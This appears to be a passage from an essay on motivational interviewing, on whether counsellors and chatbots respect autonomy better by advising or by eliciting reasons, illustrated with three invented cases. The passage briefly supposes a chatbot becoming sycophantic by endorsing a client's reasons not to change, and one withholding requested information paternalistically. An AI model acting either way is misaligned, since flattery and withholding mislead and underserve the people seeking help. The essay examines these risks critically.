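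Good advice could also help people decide for themselves. If a chatbot explains how to compare two mortgages, the user may manage alone the next time. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning undecided people to a chatbot that advises or one that elicits their own reasons, then giving everyone a new decision a few weeks later without a chatbot. They would need to measure how well people reasoned as well as how confident they were, because Fitzsimons and Lehmann's research with students shows that people can be confident in a choice they made partly out of defiance.

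### When people ask for advice

Suppose a woman who has just learned that she has diabetes asks, "What should I eat for breakfast?" A counsellor who answers "What do you think might work for you?" is ignoring what she said. She has already decided to eat differently, so she needs information rather than help resolving ambivalence. Withholding that information to protect her autonomy is paternalistic, because the counsellor is overruling her judgement about what kind of help she needs.

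Self-determination theory supports this objection because it distinguishes autonomy from independence. On that view, a person can rely on an expert and remain fully autonomous, and a counsellor who insists that clients work everything out for themselves has confused the two. Some of GPTCoach's users wanted more specific advice, and nothing suggests they were wrong about what they needed.

Advice doesn't generally drive people away, either. Fitzsimons and Lehmann cite a study of a breast cancer prevention trial in which patients were 13 times more likely to take part if their doctors had advised them to enrol. Doctors may have recommended the trial mainly to patients who were already interested, but few patients can have reacted against the advice.

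MI counsellors reply that they do give advice, but ask permission first, and that a client's question counts as permission. Asking takes one sentence, and it also helps people who want advice but haven't said so. However, polite people tend to say yes, and a chatbot that asks "Would you like some suggestions?" in every message turns permission into a formality. Asking permission still answers most of the objection. The autonomy argument then applies only to advising too early, and the practical reason to avoid that is often enough on its own. The woman with diabetes may work nights or take insulin, and a chatbot that doesn't ask about her circumstances could recommend the wrong breakfast.

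### Is eliciting a gentler way of steering?

The other objection is that MI may threaten autonomy more than advice does. *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* describes MI as more goal-driven and directional than Carl Rogers's therapy, from which it took many of its techniques. Because the counsellor reflects only some of their remarks, clients hear a selective version of their own thoughts. A man who is told "You should drink less" can see the attempt to influence him and refuse, but he may not notice such an attempt in a series of skilful questions. If autonomy means acting for reasons one endorses, the counsellor is influencing which reasons the client endorses.

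*Toward systematic integration* criticises the MI theorists Miller and Rose for emphasising change talk as an active ingredient of MI without adopting autonomy as a basic principle. It argues that counsellors should treat autonomy as a human need, not merely as a means of producing change. A counsellor who says "It's up to you" only because it lowers resistance would have no reason to keep saying so if it stopped working.

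Defenders of MI can answer that the reasons come from the client, who is free to reject any reflection that seems wrong. But a counsellor can still mislead by choosing which reasons to reflect, as a lawyer can mislead a jury by quoting accurate testimony selectively. A better answer is to be open about the aim. The counsellor can say at the start, "You've told me you'd like to drink less, so I'll ask mostly about that. Tell me if it feels one-sided." Counsellors shouldn't choose reflections in a way that would make clients feel tricked if they found out. Most people who come for help with their drinking probably wouldn't mind learning how the reflections were chosen.

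Giving up steering also carries a risk, because the counsellor may end up endorsing the client's reasons not to change. For *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experienced counsellors rated 3,836 replies that licensed counsellors in China had typed to resistant clients. They found strong respect for the client's autonomy in only 13% of the replies, weak respect in 72% and none in 15%. In one illustration, a client says that family duties leave no room for rest. The model answer begins "Exactly" and acknowledges how much responsibility the client carries. It puts no pressure on the client, but it also endorses the reason for not resting, and an MI coder might well say that it encourages sustain talk. A chatbot that tried to respect autonomy only in this way could easily become sycophantic.

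Sometimes a counsellor should not prefer one outcome, and in MI the counsellor then stays neutral instead of steering. *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* offers one framework for both persuasive conversations and conversations in "equipoise", where the counsellor favours neither option. Steering is easiest to defend when the client has chosen the goal and there is good evidence that reaching it would benefit them. Neither condition holds when someone is deciding whether to learn their risk of an incurable disease. The counsellor should then give both sides equal attention and provide any facts the person needs.

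### Three cases

The following cases are invented. In the first, a man says, "My doctor wants me to cut down, and she's probably right, but the pub is where my friends are." He is ambivalent, he raised the subject himself, and drinking less would probably improve his health, so a counsellor can openly favour cutting down. But so far the reason for change is mainly his doctor's. A list of tips would come too early, and saying "It's great that you're listening to your doctor!" would praise him for obedience. A better reply would be, "Part of you agrees with her. What would you get out of drinking less?"

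If the client answers that he is tired of waking at four in the morning, he has given his own reason to drink less. The counsellor can then ask if he would like to hear some ways of seeing his friends without drinking as much. But if his hands shake in the morning until he has a drink, the counsellor should tell him, without waiting for permission, to see a doctor before he cuts down, because stopping suddenly could cause seizures. He needs to know this to make a choice he would stand by.

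In another conversation, a woman says, "We've been married for 19 years and I feel like a lodger. Should I leave?" She has asked for advice, but telling her whether to leave would be a mistake, because the counsellor has heard only her side and doesn't know enough to say which choice is better for her. Eliciting her reasons for leaving would be no better, since she hasn't decided to leave. The counsellor could ask what she would miss and what she would be glad to leave behind, and reflect both answers with equal care. The decisional balance exercise may discourage a drinker from changing, but it suits this decision well.

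A chatbot can stay neutral about the marriage and still give her facts. If she asks what would happen to the house, or how couples' counselling works, it should tell her what it can. If she presses for an opinion, it should admit that it doesn't know enough instead of replying with another question. If she is afraid of her husband, her safety comes first, and the counsellor should help her plan for it whether or not she has decided to leave.

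Finally, a widow says, "My husband died in March. I don't want advice, I just need to tell someone about him." She isn't considering a change, so there is no change talk to elicit, and she has refused advice. She needs someone to follow her lead, perhaps with "You want people to know who he was" and then, if she pauses, "What was he like?" Suggesting a support group would ignore her request. Telling her "He'd be so proud of how strong you're being" is well meant, but may make her feel that she has to stay strong.

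Gordon would rule out sympathy too, which seems too strict. Saying "I'm so sorry" doesn't undermine her autonomy, but "You'll feel better in time" moves her on before she has said what she came to say. If she talked of wanting to die, the counsellor would have to be direct, as in any crisis. If she asks whether it is normal to hear his key in the door, she is asking for information, and the chatbot should tell her that many bereaved people have experiences like this.
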